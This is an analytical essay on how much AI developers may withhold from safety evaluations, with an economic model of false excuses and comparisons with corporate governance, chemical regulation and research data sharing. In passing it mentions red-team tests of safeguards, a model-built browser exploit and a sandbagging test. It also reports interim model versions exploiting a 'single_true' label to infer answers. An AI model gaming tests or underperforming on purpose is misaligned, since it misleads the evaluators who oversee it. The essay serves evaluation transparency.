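To justify withholding part of an evaluation, a developer has to name that part and the harm that publishing it would do, rather than use a stock sentence like the one in Anthropic's 2025 transparency report. Readers can then ask whether publication would cause that harm, and whether the developer could prevent it by withholding less.

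It also matters whether secrecy protects the public, as it could when a developer withholds questions about weapons, or mainly protects the company, as when it withholds a clever scaffold that competitors could use. Secrecy can also protect both. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that details of a model's safeguards could help attackers get around them and could also be valuable to rival companies.

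### Information hazards

One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions about creating biological threats, which OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific. Many of them concern tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in the laboratory and seldom write down. OpenAI suspects that lacking this know-how is one of the main things holding novices back. The answer key would therefore collect solutions to the problems that stop people from making biological weapons, which is as strong a reason for secrecy as a developer is likely to have.

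That case does not extend to how OpenAI marked the answers. Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning threshold, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as successes, to avoid underestimating the model, the score was 90%. Whether Astra falls above or below the threshold therefore depends only on how refusals are marked. OpenAI published both scores, the number and format of the questions, and the source of the threshold, none of which would help anyone make a weapon.

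OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards with three detailed attack scenarios, each involving a different pathogen and attacker. It did not publish the scenarios, citing information hazards, but showed them to a few trusted outsiders.

A developer that cannot publish its test items can still describe them. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance post from a Canadian government department, recommends explaining how the evaluators created and checked the dataset, possibly with artificial examples. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance that an association of AI developers published in March 2025, divides information about biological tests into what developers should publish, share with trusted experts or keep private. Like the STREAM standard, it asks developers to publish one example question with the hazardous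 details removed.

A test isn't hazardous just because it is about biology. For another Astra test, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a published dataset about errors in common laboratory protocols, and made them open-ended. Keeping the adapted questions secret would do little for public safety, since the protocols are already in print. In a further test, Astra had to predict how viruses that infect bacteria would mutate. OpenAI says this task is not directly relevant to threats, so it would need a different reason to withhold the data.

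In cybersecurity, the danger of publishing details is often temporary. OpenAI's experts had Astra search for unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that the build they were testing lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI withholds the product names, detailed configurations and workings of the attacks because some systems may still have the flaws. It did publish the harness, the reasoning effort, the maximum number of subagents (helpers that work on parts of the task) and the limits on human help. Once users have installed fixes, OpenAI will have much less reason to withhold the rest. For weaknesses in AI models themselves, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may share details more widely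 after a fix or after a set period, such as 12 months.

Prompts are a harder case in safeguard evaluations, because a prompt that gets past a model's refusals is itself dangerous. ISED Canada warns that publishing everything about such a test would give the public a step-by-step guide to attacking the model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many experts want developers to publish the scaffolding and fine-tuning they used to strengthen a model for a test, but it found too little agreement to recommend this. It suggests that developers could instead publish the hours they spent or general principles, such as whether the model had tools.

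The Forum also reports an argument that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense for methods and transcripts, since a model that failed probably did not produce a working recipe, but it makes less sense for the questions and answer key, which are just as dangerous whatever the model scored.

Some developers also withhold the result, which leaves outsiders with nothing to reproduce. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Anthropic's model report for Claude Opus 4.5 mentions several informative tests without giving their results, though he said he understood why. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers generally publish high-level findings, except those that would confirm a specific new biological threat or an exploitable weakness in a model.

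### Held-out tests

Developers also keep test items secret so that models cannot learn the answers in advance, a problem known as contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways in which items get into training data:

- A web crawler collects the benchmark's own files.
- Blog posts, teaching materials and published solutions repeat the problems.
- Datasets for fine-tuning include similar questions and answers.
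- Someone adds the items on purpose to raise a score.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they remembered about each problem. Each could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case when given only the task's ID. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark.

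*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect of contamination by fine-tuning one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples and another on a mixture that included six whole benchmarks, repeated three times. The clean copy averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks, and the contaminated copy averaged 53.3%.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to separate memory from skill. They compared a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases that test the same skill. A model that has memorised the original wording should do better on the originals. Since paraphrasing can also make a question harder, they subtracted the gap that a clean model shows:

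C = (A_original − A_paraphrase) for the tested model − (A_original − A_paraphrase) for the clean model

Here A is accuracy and C is the estimated effect of contamination. C averaged about 19 percentage points for models fine-tuned on the test questions and was close to zero for models fine-tuned only on the benchmark's legitimate training examples.

However, contamination hardly changed the order of models already in public use. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 older public models on the original questions and again on the paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. But *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) finds that suspicious gains vary between models, so similar scores may deserve different levels of trust.

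Even stable rankings offer little reassurance in a safety evaluation, because the developer often compares the score with a fixed threshold. A leak that raises every model's score by ten points leaves the ranking unchanged but can push a model over the threshold. In a capability evaluation, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, but a model that has trained on the attack prompts used in a safeguard evaluation will look safer than it is. In one set of safeguard tests on Astra, OpenAI guarded against this by taking half of the attack prompts from an attacking model that had not generated any training data.

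A held-out test is harder to repeat but can be more valid. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then used a different, older one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built an internal version from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. An outsider could rerun the public benchmark and confirm the 100%, but the internal version is better evidence of what Astra can do with an unfamiliar flaw.

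New questions also helped Xiao and Cheng detect models that had trained on the paraphrases used in their paraphrase check. The check missed these models, but comparing the models' scores with their scores on newly written questions exposed the problem.

These benefits depend on keeping the test away from the people who train the model. Bucknall and colleagues explain that outside evaluators have good reason to hide their questions from the developer. If the developer owns the secret test, it is safe from web crawlers, but outsiders cannot tell whether the developer has tuned its model to the questions.

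Secrecy can also hide mistakes. When experienced engineers reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs that did not use a particular function name. Anyone could have done this review, because the problems are public. With a private test, outsiders depend on the owner to look for faults. OpenAI did so for a private test of protein binding, which it is now retiring. By reading transcripts, it found that some interim versions of its model had used a label containing "single_true" to infer how many correct answers to expect.

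A developer can limit these drawbacks by publishing some of the items. ISED Canada proposes holding back part of each dataset and comparing scores on the secret and published parts to detect contamination. It thinks the secret part would have to be large, because developers can use published questions to generate similar training material.

The risk of contamination justifies withholding the questions, the answers and any raw outputs or marking instructions that would reveal them. It does not cover the reply limit, the number of tries or a prompt template with the question left blank. OpenAI is considering retiring its 60 questions on biological threats because models may have reached the top of the scale. If it does, contamination would no longer be a reason to hide them, though the information hazard would remain.

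### Participants' privacy and government secrets

Volunteers in a human uplift study may have agreed to take part only if their names and results stayed confidential. Anthropic's 2025 model report for Claude 4 describes a controlled trial of how much AI helps people acquire and plan the use of bioweapons. Full transcripts from such a trial could show how individual participants approached the task. But McCaslin and colleagues point out that the trial is less valuable if outsiders cannot examine its method.

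Developers can prevent most of the harm to participants' privacy by removing names and publishing figures for whole groups. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the AI system. For one test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI reports that the human comparison group was 12 independent experts with PhDs, and that the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. In such a small group, listing each person's specialism beside their score might identify someone, so a summary is reasonable. Privacy does not excuse withholding the tasks, the time limit or the instructions to each group.

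Test items can also raise privacy problems. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations that represent difficult examples from the use of its products, including some about self-harm. A company should not publish real users' words in such a set, but it could write and publish artificial examples of the same kind.

Government classification is different because the developer may have no choice. Government experts may know things about weapons that companies do not, so a test that uses their knowledge could be more realistic than any a company could write. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a leak of such a test could have large consequences for national security. Outsiders cannot judge whether a secret deserves its classification, so they must rely on the government's view of the harm. They can still ask whether the developer withheld more than the government required. Classifying the questions does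 not automatically make the model version or the number of tries secret, and an agency may agree to a public statement of the overall result.

### Contracts with outside test makers

Several of Astra's biology tests depend on other organisations' data. Velocity Bio, a company that produces measurements for drug discovery, supplied unpublished results for 411 mutations of a human protein. Dyno Therapeutics developed a test in which the model predicts whether altered virus shells will package successfully. An academic collaborator provided unpublished measurements of how bat coronaviruses enter cells.

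Confidentiality agreements would be understandable when developers get tests from companies or academics. A company that sells data loses business if a customer publishes it, and an academic may lose the chance to publish first. If developers could not promise confidentiality, they would probably get fewer fresh tests and have to rely more on public benchmarks that models may have memorised.

A contract that forbids sharing test data is a weaker reason than an information hazard, because the developer chose to sign it. The developer could have asked for permission to show the data to an independent checker, or to publish it once the test is retired. A developer that signs the same restrictive terms year after year has less of an excuse than one that accepted them once to get a test it could not obtain otherwise.

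The contract also covers only what the test maker supplied. OpenAI explained how it used Velocity Bio's data without publishing the data. The model receives measurements for about half of the mutations and predicts the rest. The score is the average R² over three datasets, where an R² of 1 means perfect predictions. Astra scored 0.40, against a provisional threshold of 0.60. Someone with similar data on another protein could build a comparable test from this description.

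A contract differs from most reasons because the other party can confirm it. The 2025 transparency index accepted a company's word about licensed data. A developer is more credible if it names the test maker and says which components the contract covers, because the test maker could then contradict it.

### Trade secrets

Companies may want to protect a scaffold, a set of prompts, an unreleased model or their sampling procedure, which is the method a model uses to generate and select its answers. Bucknall and colleagues note that some of the improvement in recent models comes from more complex sampling procedures that use more computing power. A competitor could copy such a procedure from a good description without paying for the research.

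Two of Astra's tests for AI self-improvement use OpenAI's internal materials. In one, the model has to find 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, and in the other, it writes low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. Publishing these tests in full could reveal unreleased research and details of the hardware. But OpenAI also uses them to support its claim that Astra does not reach the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement, and outsiders cannot check Astra's 78.05% score on the debugging test. Other tests in the same group are easier to imitate. In one, the model has five hours and a single H100 chip to improve a small open model, and OpenAI names the models and benchmarks. A developer can limit the harm from secrecy by not basing a safety claim on private tests alone.

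There are good arguments for respecting trade secrets, even though they mainly protect the company. Companies have less reason to invest in methods that their rivals can copy at once. Compulsory publication could also weaken safety tests. If a developer had to publish every scaffold it used in an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, it might test without its best one, and the score would understate what the model can do. Secrecy sometimes protects the public too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that methods for strengthening a model can help people misuse it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often arrange outside assessments that no law requires. If companies could report a test only by publishing it in full, they might report fewer.

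A developer that cites a result to reassure the public has chosen which result to cite and benefits if people believe it. Bucknall and colleagues describe an incentive to submit one version for outside evaluation and sell another, because the version that performs best in the evaluation may not be the one that sells best. Outsiders are unlikely to notice a swap if the company keeps its version details secret. Companies can also overstate the commercial value of a scaffold. OpenAI used the standard harness of Codex, its coding agent, for the attack on the browser, so even a demanding test of dangerous capabilities need not involve a secret harness. Comparing a company's disclosures with what competitors already publish, as the 2023 index does, is a useful check on claims of commercial value.

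Developers can avoid much of this conflict by separating their techniques from the basic facts about a test. A rival might gain a lot from the code of a new scaffold, but very little from knowing that the model had internet access and up to 64 subagents. For model versions, Bucknall and colleagues suggest an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing about how a model works. Readers could then see whether two tests used the same version, and whether customers have that version too.

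A developer can identify a version without giving people access to it. Some of Astra's biology results come from a "helpful-only" version, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack. That risk is a public-safety reason for restricting access, and a company that relies on it should not describe it as commercial.

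The weight a trade secret deserves should depend on how the developer uses the result. A company that advertises a coding score can reasonably keep its scaffold secret, as long as it says it used a special one. If it uses the score to argue that a model is safe to release, someone outside the company needs to know more. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the risk of leaks with confidentiality agreements and technical controls, so protecting a secret from competitors does not require hiding it from every evaluator.

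### Practical limits and missing documentation

Some evaluations are hard to repeat even though publishing them would harm nobody. The model may no longer exist, its replies may vary, or the test may need experts and money that outsiders do not have. These obstacles do not excuse a developer from documenting the evaluation. It can still publish the prompts, settings and outputs of a test on a retired model, for example. Even a simple question set is hard to repeat if the developer never recorded its settings.

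Documentation takes time, and McCaslin and colleagues note that companies usually write model reports to tight commercial schedules. They also cite OpenAI's o3 report, which included an open-ended version of ProtocolQA. Making the questions open-ended may have improved the test, but outsiders can follow such a change only if the developer documents it well. A developer that ran out of time or failed to record a setting should admit it instead of calling the evaluation irreproducible.

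Random variation is the weakest practical excuse, because developers can deal with it by running a test several times and publishing a margin of error. ISED Canada, for example, gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. In a test of whether Astra can underperform on purpose, OpenAI used 400 questions with three samples of each and published 95% intervals. Random variation is also a reason to publish the original prompts, because without them an outsider who reruns a test could mistake the effect of different wording for chance.

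Retiring a model is a better excuse, but it excuses only the missing model version. Outsiders cannot rerun a test on a model the company has switched off, though the company usually decides when to do that. Charnock and colleagues stress that independent replication depends on continued access to a model after newer ones have replaced it. Old scores also become harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that figures for earlier models in the Astra report may come from later versions than those it tested at launch, and that changes in graders and datasets make many older scores unsuitable for direct comparison. Once a model is unavailable, its stored outputs may be the only evidence outsiders can still examine, so developers should publish as many as they safely can.

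The need for expert labour and the expense limit how many outsiders can attempt a repeat. Red-teaming and uplift studies need human experts and more time than automated tests, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Few university groups could easily afford to repeat a browser attack that took 41 hours with up to 64 subagents. The others could still check the protocol for weaknesses or repeat a cheaper part. Developers also need staff time to protect a model while outsiders test it, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. These demands may excuse a company from arranging access for every researcher who asks, but they do not excuse withholding a list of settings it already has.

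### Reasons and components

In the table, "yes" means a reason can justify withholding a whole component, "part" means it can justify withholding some of it, and "no" means it normally justifies withholding none of it. For the model version, "part" means the developer may be unable or unwilling to give access but should still identify the version.

| Reason | Model version | Test items | Prompts | Scaffold | Settings | Grading method | Raw outputs |
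|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | Part | Yes | Part | Part | No | Part | Yes |
| Held-out test | No | Yes, until the test retires | No | No | No | Part | Part |
| Privacy of participants or users | No | Part | No | No | No | No | Part |
| Government classification | No | Yes | Part | Part | No | Part | Yes |
| Contract with a test maker | No | Yes | Part | Part | No | Part | Part |
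| Trade secret | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | No | Part |
| Retired model | Part | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Random variation | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Expert labour or cost | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

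## How a permitted excuse becomes a loophole: the incentives and the record in other fields

If outsiders cannot check a developer's reason for secrecy, a company with a weak evaluation can cite an information hazard or a trade secret as easily as a company that has something to protect. Economists have studied a closely related question since the early 1980s, namely when sellers and company managers reveal what they know. In practice, company codes, chemical regulation and scientific journals have all allowed explanations or promises in place of what they required.

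### Why silence usually counts against a company

Suppose every developer has run an evaluation and knows how well the result would hold up if outsiders repeated it. This is the evaluation's quality, q, which ranges from 0 (the result would not hold up at all) to 1 (it would hold up completely). Readers do not know any developer's q, but they know that all values between 0 and 1 are equally common. Each developer wants readers to think as highly of its evaluation as possible, and can either publish enough to reveal its q or say nothing.

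If nobody published, readers would rate every evaluation at the average, 0.5. Any developer whose evaluation was above 0.5 would then gain by publishing. The average among those who hadn't published would then fall to 0.25, so developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would gain by publishing too. That would lower the average to 0.125, and the process would continue until almost everyone had published. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that it leads to full disclosure when disclosure is truthful and free.

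Real companies withhold a good deal, so later economists looked for conditions that stop the unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* covers two. Robert Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure, such as the loss from helping a competitor. On the scale used here, if publishing costs a developer c, only developers with a quality above 2c publish. A developer at exactly 2c would have c left after publishing, the same as it gets by staying silent, since silent developers average c. With a cost of 0.1, the bottom fifth stay silent. A trade secret can create such a cost, but readers still infer low quality from silence because they know that only developers with low scores find publication too expensive.

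Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose disclosure would change a company's share price but not its future earnings. The answer associated with his work is that outsiders do not know whether the managers have any information to disclose. Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) likewise finds that this uncertainty leads to partial disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes the same mechanism for sellers and buyers. Buyers cannot assume the worst about a silent seller, because some silent sellers have nothing to tell, and sellers with bad enough news can hide among them.

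### What a believable excuse does

The same reasoning applies if we replace "has nothing to disclose" with "has a genuine reason not to disclose". Let p be the share of developers with a genuine reason. These developers never publish, and their reasons are unrelated to the quality of their evaluations, which therefore averages 0.5. All other developers can either publish or falsely claim to have a genuine reason. The claim carries no penalty, and nobody can check it.

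Readers cannot tell the explanations apart, so they give every developer that explains the same estimate, which is the average quality of the whole group. A developer without a reason publishes if its quality is above that estimate and uses the excuse if it is below. Call the cut-off t. The developers that explain are then a share p with a genuine reason and an average quality of 1/2, and a share (1 − p)t with a false one and an average quality of t/2. Since the cut-off has to equal the average of the whole group:

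t = [p × 1/2 + (1 − p)t × t/2] / [p + (1 − p)t]

Multiplying out gives (1 − p)t² + 2pt − p = 0, and the positive solution is:

t = √p / (1 + √p)

A fraction (1 − p)t = √p − p of all developers then give false excuses. Another p have a genuine reason, so √p of all developers give an explanation, and the false share of those explanations is (√p − p)/√p, or 1 − √p.

If a quarter of developers have a genuine reason (p = 0.25), the cut-off is 0.33. Another quarter use the excuse falsely, so half of all explanations are false. If only 4% have a genuine reason, the cut-off drops to 0.17 and the share of developers who explain falls from 50% to 20%, but four fifths of their explanations are false. The excuse therefore does less damage overall when genuine reasons are rare, but each use of it deserves more suspicion.

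Honest developers also lose. At p = 0.25, readers rate a developer with a genuine reason at 0.33, although such developers average 0.5. Honest developers would benefit from a way to prove their reason.

Now suppose a checker exposes half of the false excuses and never accuses an honest developer. Readers learn the true quality of an exposed developer, but it suffers no further consequence. It ends up where it would have been if it had published, so it lost nothing by trying. The check also removes some bad evaluations from the group that readers still believe, which makes the excuse more attractive. If the checker exposes a share d of false excuses, the equation becomes:

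(1 − p)(1 − d)t² + 2pt − p = 0

At p = 0.25 and d = 0.5, the cut-off rises from 0.33 to 0.39. More developers try the excuse than before, although fewer get away with it.

If exposed false excuses are penalized, a developer can lose by trying one. Let F be the penalty, measured on the quality scale, so that a penalty of 0.5 hurts a developer as much as readers lowering their estimate by 0.5. A false excuse is worth d(q − F) + (1 − d)V on average, where V is readers' estimate of the explanations that survive, while publishing is worth q. If every explanation is genuine, V is 0.5, and even a developer with a quality of 0 gains nothing from a false excuse once F is at least (1 − d)/(2d). If a checker exposes half of false excuses (d = 0.5), the penalty must be at least 0.5.

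| Rule, with p = 0.25 | Cut-off t | Developers that try a false excuse | Developers that get away with it | False share of surviving explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.33 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Half exposed, no penalty | 0.39 | 29% | 15% | 37% |
| Half exposed, penalty of 0.25 | 0.17 | 12.5% | 6% | 20% |
| Half exposed, penalty of 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty must rise steeply as checks become rarer. If the checker exposes only one false excuse in ten, the penalty has to be 4.5, more than four times the full range of the quality scale.

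These numbers depend on several assumptions:

- **Disclosure is truthful.** A developer that publishes cannot also choose its luckiest run, as it might in practice.
- **Readers know p and draw the right conclusions.** Trusting readers would rate explanations more highly, so more developers would use false ones.
- **Reasons are unrelated to quality.** If tests of dangerous capabilities are both the most hazardous to publish and the most carefully run, genuine explanations come from better-than-average evaluations, and hiding among them is more attractive.
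- **The checker makes no false accusations.** A real checker would sometimes reject a genuine reason, and a large penalty would then fall on an honest developer.
- **Developers care only about what readers think.** Some companies would refuse to lie even if they could gain by it.

A different spread of quality would change the figures but not the basic incentive. The example shows how excuses, checks and penalties affect one another and is not an estimate of how often AI companies give false reasons.

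The example is also optimistic in assuming that readers give every explanation less credit because some are false. The scoring rules of the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index made no such deduction, so any developer that preferred not to publish did better by explaining.

### "Comply or explain" in British companies

British company governance has the longest-running explanation clause with good data. The UK's Combined Code, in force from 1998 to 2004, set out how listed companies should organise their boards, for example by separating the jobs of chairman and chief executive. A company could depart from a provision if it explained why. Shareholders, not a regulator, were supposed to judge the explanation.

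*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 large non-financial companies and found that compliance rose, but that companies that did not comply often gave standard explanations. The working-paper version (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005) used the companies' annual reports to check compliance with eight provisions, which gave 10,288 combinations of company, year and provision. Companies complied in 84.7% of them, and average compliance with a provision rose from 76.7% in 1998 to 91.4% in 2004.

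When a company did not comply, the researchers classed its explanation as missing, general, or specific. A specific explanation gave verifiable details about the company's own circumstances. In 1998, for example, BBA said it had not named a senior independent director because three new non-executive directors had joined within the past year and it wanted the board to settle first. Reuters and Rentokil Initial gave general explanations. Reuters wrote in 1999 that it considered such an appointment "unnecessary at present", and Rentokil Initial defended its long service contracts as in the company's best interests. The stock sentence in Anthropic's 2025 transparency report would also count as general.

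Companies gave no explanation in 17% of cases, although the code required one. For most provisions, about two in ten departures came with no explanation, six with a general one and two with a specific one. The share counted as specific may be too high, because the researchers did not judge whether an explanation made business sense. Some of the facts they could check were wrong.

Explanations also seldom improved. Most companies repeated the same one every year until they switched to full compliance. If shareholders had pressed for better reasons, some companies would probably have replaced a general explanation with a specific one before complying. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and explained this poorly or not at all, and shareholders apparently didn't object while business was good. In July 2004, after taking over a rival, it issued its first profit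 warning. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September.

Yet the explanations contained useful information. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues compared the share returns of companies that complied fully or gave specific explanations with those of companies that gave general explanations or none. They report that the first group returned 5% a year more on average, and over 12% more when they compared companies of similar size and valuation. Companies that did not comply but gave specific explanations did about as well as those that complied. The comparison does not control for momentum (the tendency of rising shares to keep rising), and a good explanation probably reflects good management rather than causing it. But investors could have learned something from whether a company gave a specific reason or a stock phrase, and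 most apparently ignored the difference.

The clause worked best for the provision on senior independent directors. More than 40% of the explanations for departing from it were specific, compared with roughly 20% for most other provisions, and companies gave a variety of reasons. Specific explanations became more common overall after 2001, perhaps because the Enron and WorldCom scandals had made investors more attentive. Companies with poor explanations also moved to compliance faster, which may account for part of the increase.

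A clause of this kind can also make a stricter code possible. Sir Win Bischoff, then chairman of the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees the later UK Corporate Governance Code, argued that "comply or explain" had allowed more demanding standards than hard rules could. *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) reports his figure that 94% of companies in 2014 met all the code's provisions, or all but one or two. It also reports that the council was about to scrutinise companies' explanations, so the council evidently still had doubts about them.

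A British company's explanation tells shareholders more than an AI developer's explanation tells its readers. A company that explains why it has no independent directors has still told shareholders that it has none, so they can decide whether they mind. Readers of an AI developer's explanation of why its test cannot be reproduced still do not know how good the test was. Shareholders can also vote against directors or sell their shares, whereas the people exposed to the risks of an AI model may have no dealings with its developer. However, AI developers' explanations would be easier to scrutinize. There are only a few large developers, so outsiders could read every explanation carefully, which few investors do for hundreds of companies.

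### Confidentiality claims for chemicals

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, companies must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical. They can claim parts of the notice as confidential business information, which EPA then keeps from the public. The law is a useful comparison because it had hardly any checks until Congress made reviews compulsory in 2016.

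In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that, under the old system, about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained some information that the company claimed as confidential. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treated a claim as valid unless it challenged it, and it challenged only about 14 a year because challenges took too much staff time. Companies withdrew nearly all the claims that EPA challenged. In 2009 GAO again put the share at about 95% and noted that EPA did not challenge most claims.

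This evidence does not show that nearly all claims were false. A notice counts towards the 95% even if the company claimed only one item in it, and EPA picked claims it already suspected were improper. Some companies may also have decided that a genuine secret was not worth a dispute. GAO mentions a 1992 EPA study that found extensive problems with improper claims, but EPA had no current figure for their number. If a company lost only the secrecy when it withdrew a claim, it had the same incentives as in the worked example with a weak check and no penalty.

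The secrecy kept useful information from state regulators. In a study with EPA and chemical companies, Illinois regulators found that toxicity information submitted under the act helped them identify highly toxic substances to include in emergency plans. They also found companies that had reported to EPA but not to the state. Industry representatives told GAO that companies made confidentiality claims in good faith, but that the information did not always need lasting protection. They said they could accept renewing the claims after five years or more.

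The 2016 reform requires EPA to review within 90 days every claim to keep a chemical's identity secret once the chemical is on the market, and at least 25% of most other secrecy claims. Companies have to justify their claims. When EPA denies one, it has to give the company written reasons, and the company can appeal in federal court.

EPA was slow to implement the reform. Twenty months after it passed, Schwarz and Denison (2018), of the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, reported on what they received when they asked EPA for its public files on about 70 new chemicals. They found that EPA was still pervasively failing to make companies justify their claims adequately, and did not appear to be reviewing those claims.

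More recent figures show a working review. According to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, EPA made final decisions on 10,693 cases that it received between June 2016 and April 2025:

| EPA's decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every claim under review | 6,483 | 61% |
| Denied every claim under review | 3,042 | 28% |
| Approved some and denied others | 1,168 | 11% |

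Under the new system, EPA made about 1,200 decisions a year on companies' secrecy claims, compared with 14 challenges a year under the old one, although one case can contain several claims. Companies withdrew their claims in another 573 cases. EPA rejected at least part of what a company wanted to keep secret in 39% of the decided cases. This figure does not measure dishonesty, because EPA can reject a claim to a genuine secret if the company justifies it badly. Nobody can say whether the reform made companies more careful, because EPA did not review claims systematically before 2016.

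The 61% is evidence in favour of explanations, because officials who could see the information accepted the company's reasons in full in most decided cases. But the public has little basis for judging those decisions. EDF, the same advocacy group, found that EPA gave the same one-sentence rationale for 608 of 609 full approvals, writing that the company's justification "adequately supported" its claims without saying how. Reviewers can therefore use stock wording, just as companies do.

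Reviews also take time. In October 2024, EPA had 7,121 cases under review, up from 5,862 three months earlier, largely because companies had made new claims in a regular reporting round.

Most claims made since the reform expire after ten years unless EPA grants an extension. The first expired in June 2026. *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, counts 294 claims on EPA's initial list. EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026) explains that the agency must review every extension request but can review only a sample of other new claims. A claim lapses if the company does not request an extension in time. However, the information stays secret while EPA is late with its notice or review, so a staff shortage prolongs secrecy. For information other than a chemical's identity, a company can also ask EPA to rely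 on the justification it originally submitted, even though the need for secrecy may have faded since.

The biggest difference from AI is that EPA already has the information a company wants to keep from the public, while an AI developer that withholds an evaluation may have shown it to nobody outside the company. EPA can also check a confidentiality claim against public sources, and has denied some claims after finding the supposedly secret information there. An outsider checking an AI developer's claim of an information hazard has no comparable sources to search, because the hazardous items are the ones nobody has published. EPA's rejection rate also comes from commercial claims, so it can't be used to estimate how many claims about dangerous information would survive a review.

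### Papers that promise data "on request"

Scientific journals often require a data availability statement, in which researchers tell readers how to get the data behind a paper. Many researchers write that they will share the data on request. Like an excuse, this promise lets them meet a requirement without publishing any data.

*Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) tested such promises on a large scale. It covered all the articles that 333 open-access BioMed Central journals published in January 2019. Of these 3,556 articles, 381 linked to data in an online repository (Watson, *Many researchers say they'll share data*). In another 1,792, the researchers had said they were willing to share their data, so the team asked for it. Only 254 authors replied and 123 provided data, which is 6.8% of those who had offered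 it (metaresearch.nl, *Promised Data Unavailable?*).

Smaller studies had similar results. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* describes emails to 38 researchers who had indicated that their data were available. Sixteen replied, and six provided data. In *Data sharing statements*, a study of clinical research, 137 of 419 authors replied, and 43 were able or willing to share. Another 49 said they would share if certain conditions were met.

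A low response rate does not prove that the original promises were dishonest, because researchers change jobs, lose files and ignore emails from strangers. But some researchers mentioned obstacles only when asked for their data. Of the 26 authors in the clinical study who refused, ten cited ethical or legal restrictions and four cited intellectual property. Those may be good reasons, but the authors had offered the data on request in their published papers.

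Requiring a data-sharing statement does not necessarily increase sharing. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared 65 trials published before medical editors adopted a policy on such statements with 65 published afterwards. No trial in the earlier group had a detailed statement, and 11 in the later group did, but the researchers obtained data for only two trials in each group. Five of the later statements offered data on request, and none of those five teams answered when asked. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest improvement in sharing.

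Reminding researchers of the rules may not help much either. Savage and Vickers (2009), in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, asked ten researchers for data from papers in two journals that explicitly required authors to share. Four refused, and still refused when reminded of the requirement. Their papers were already in print, so they had little to lose by refusing.

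*Willingness to Share Research Data* bears directly on the theory that the evaluations developers withhold are on average worse than those they publish. It examined 49 papers whose authors had received requests for data. Some data arrived for 21 of them. Another 12 authors promised to send data later but had not done so six years on. The researchers recalculated the results reported as statistically significant and found 49 with misreported p-values (a p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect). The papers whose authors had shared nothing contained about half of the results but 36 of the errors, an error rate of about 6%, against 2% for the papers with shared data. Authors may have withheld data because they knew their results were weak, or the same carelessness may have caused both the errors and the missing files. Either way, readers would have been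 right to trust the papers without shared data a little less.

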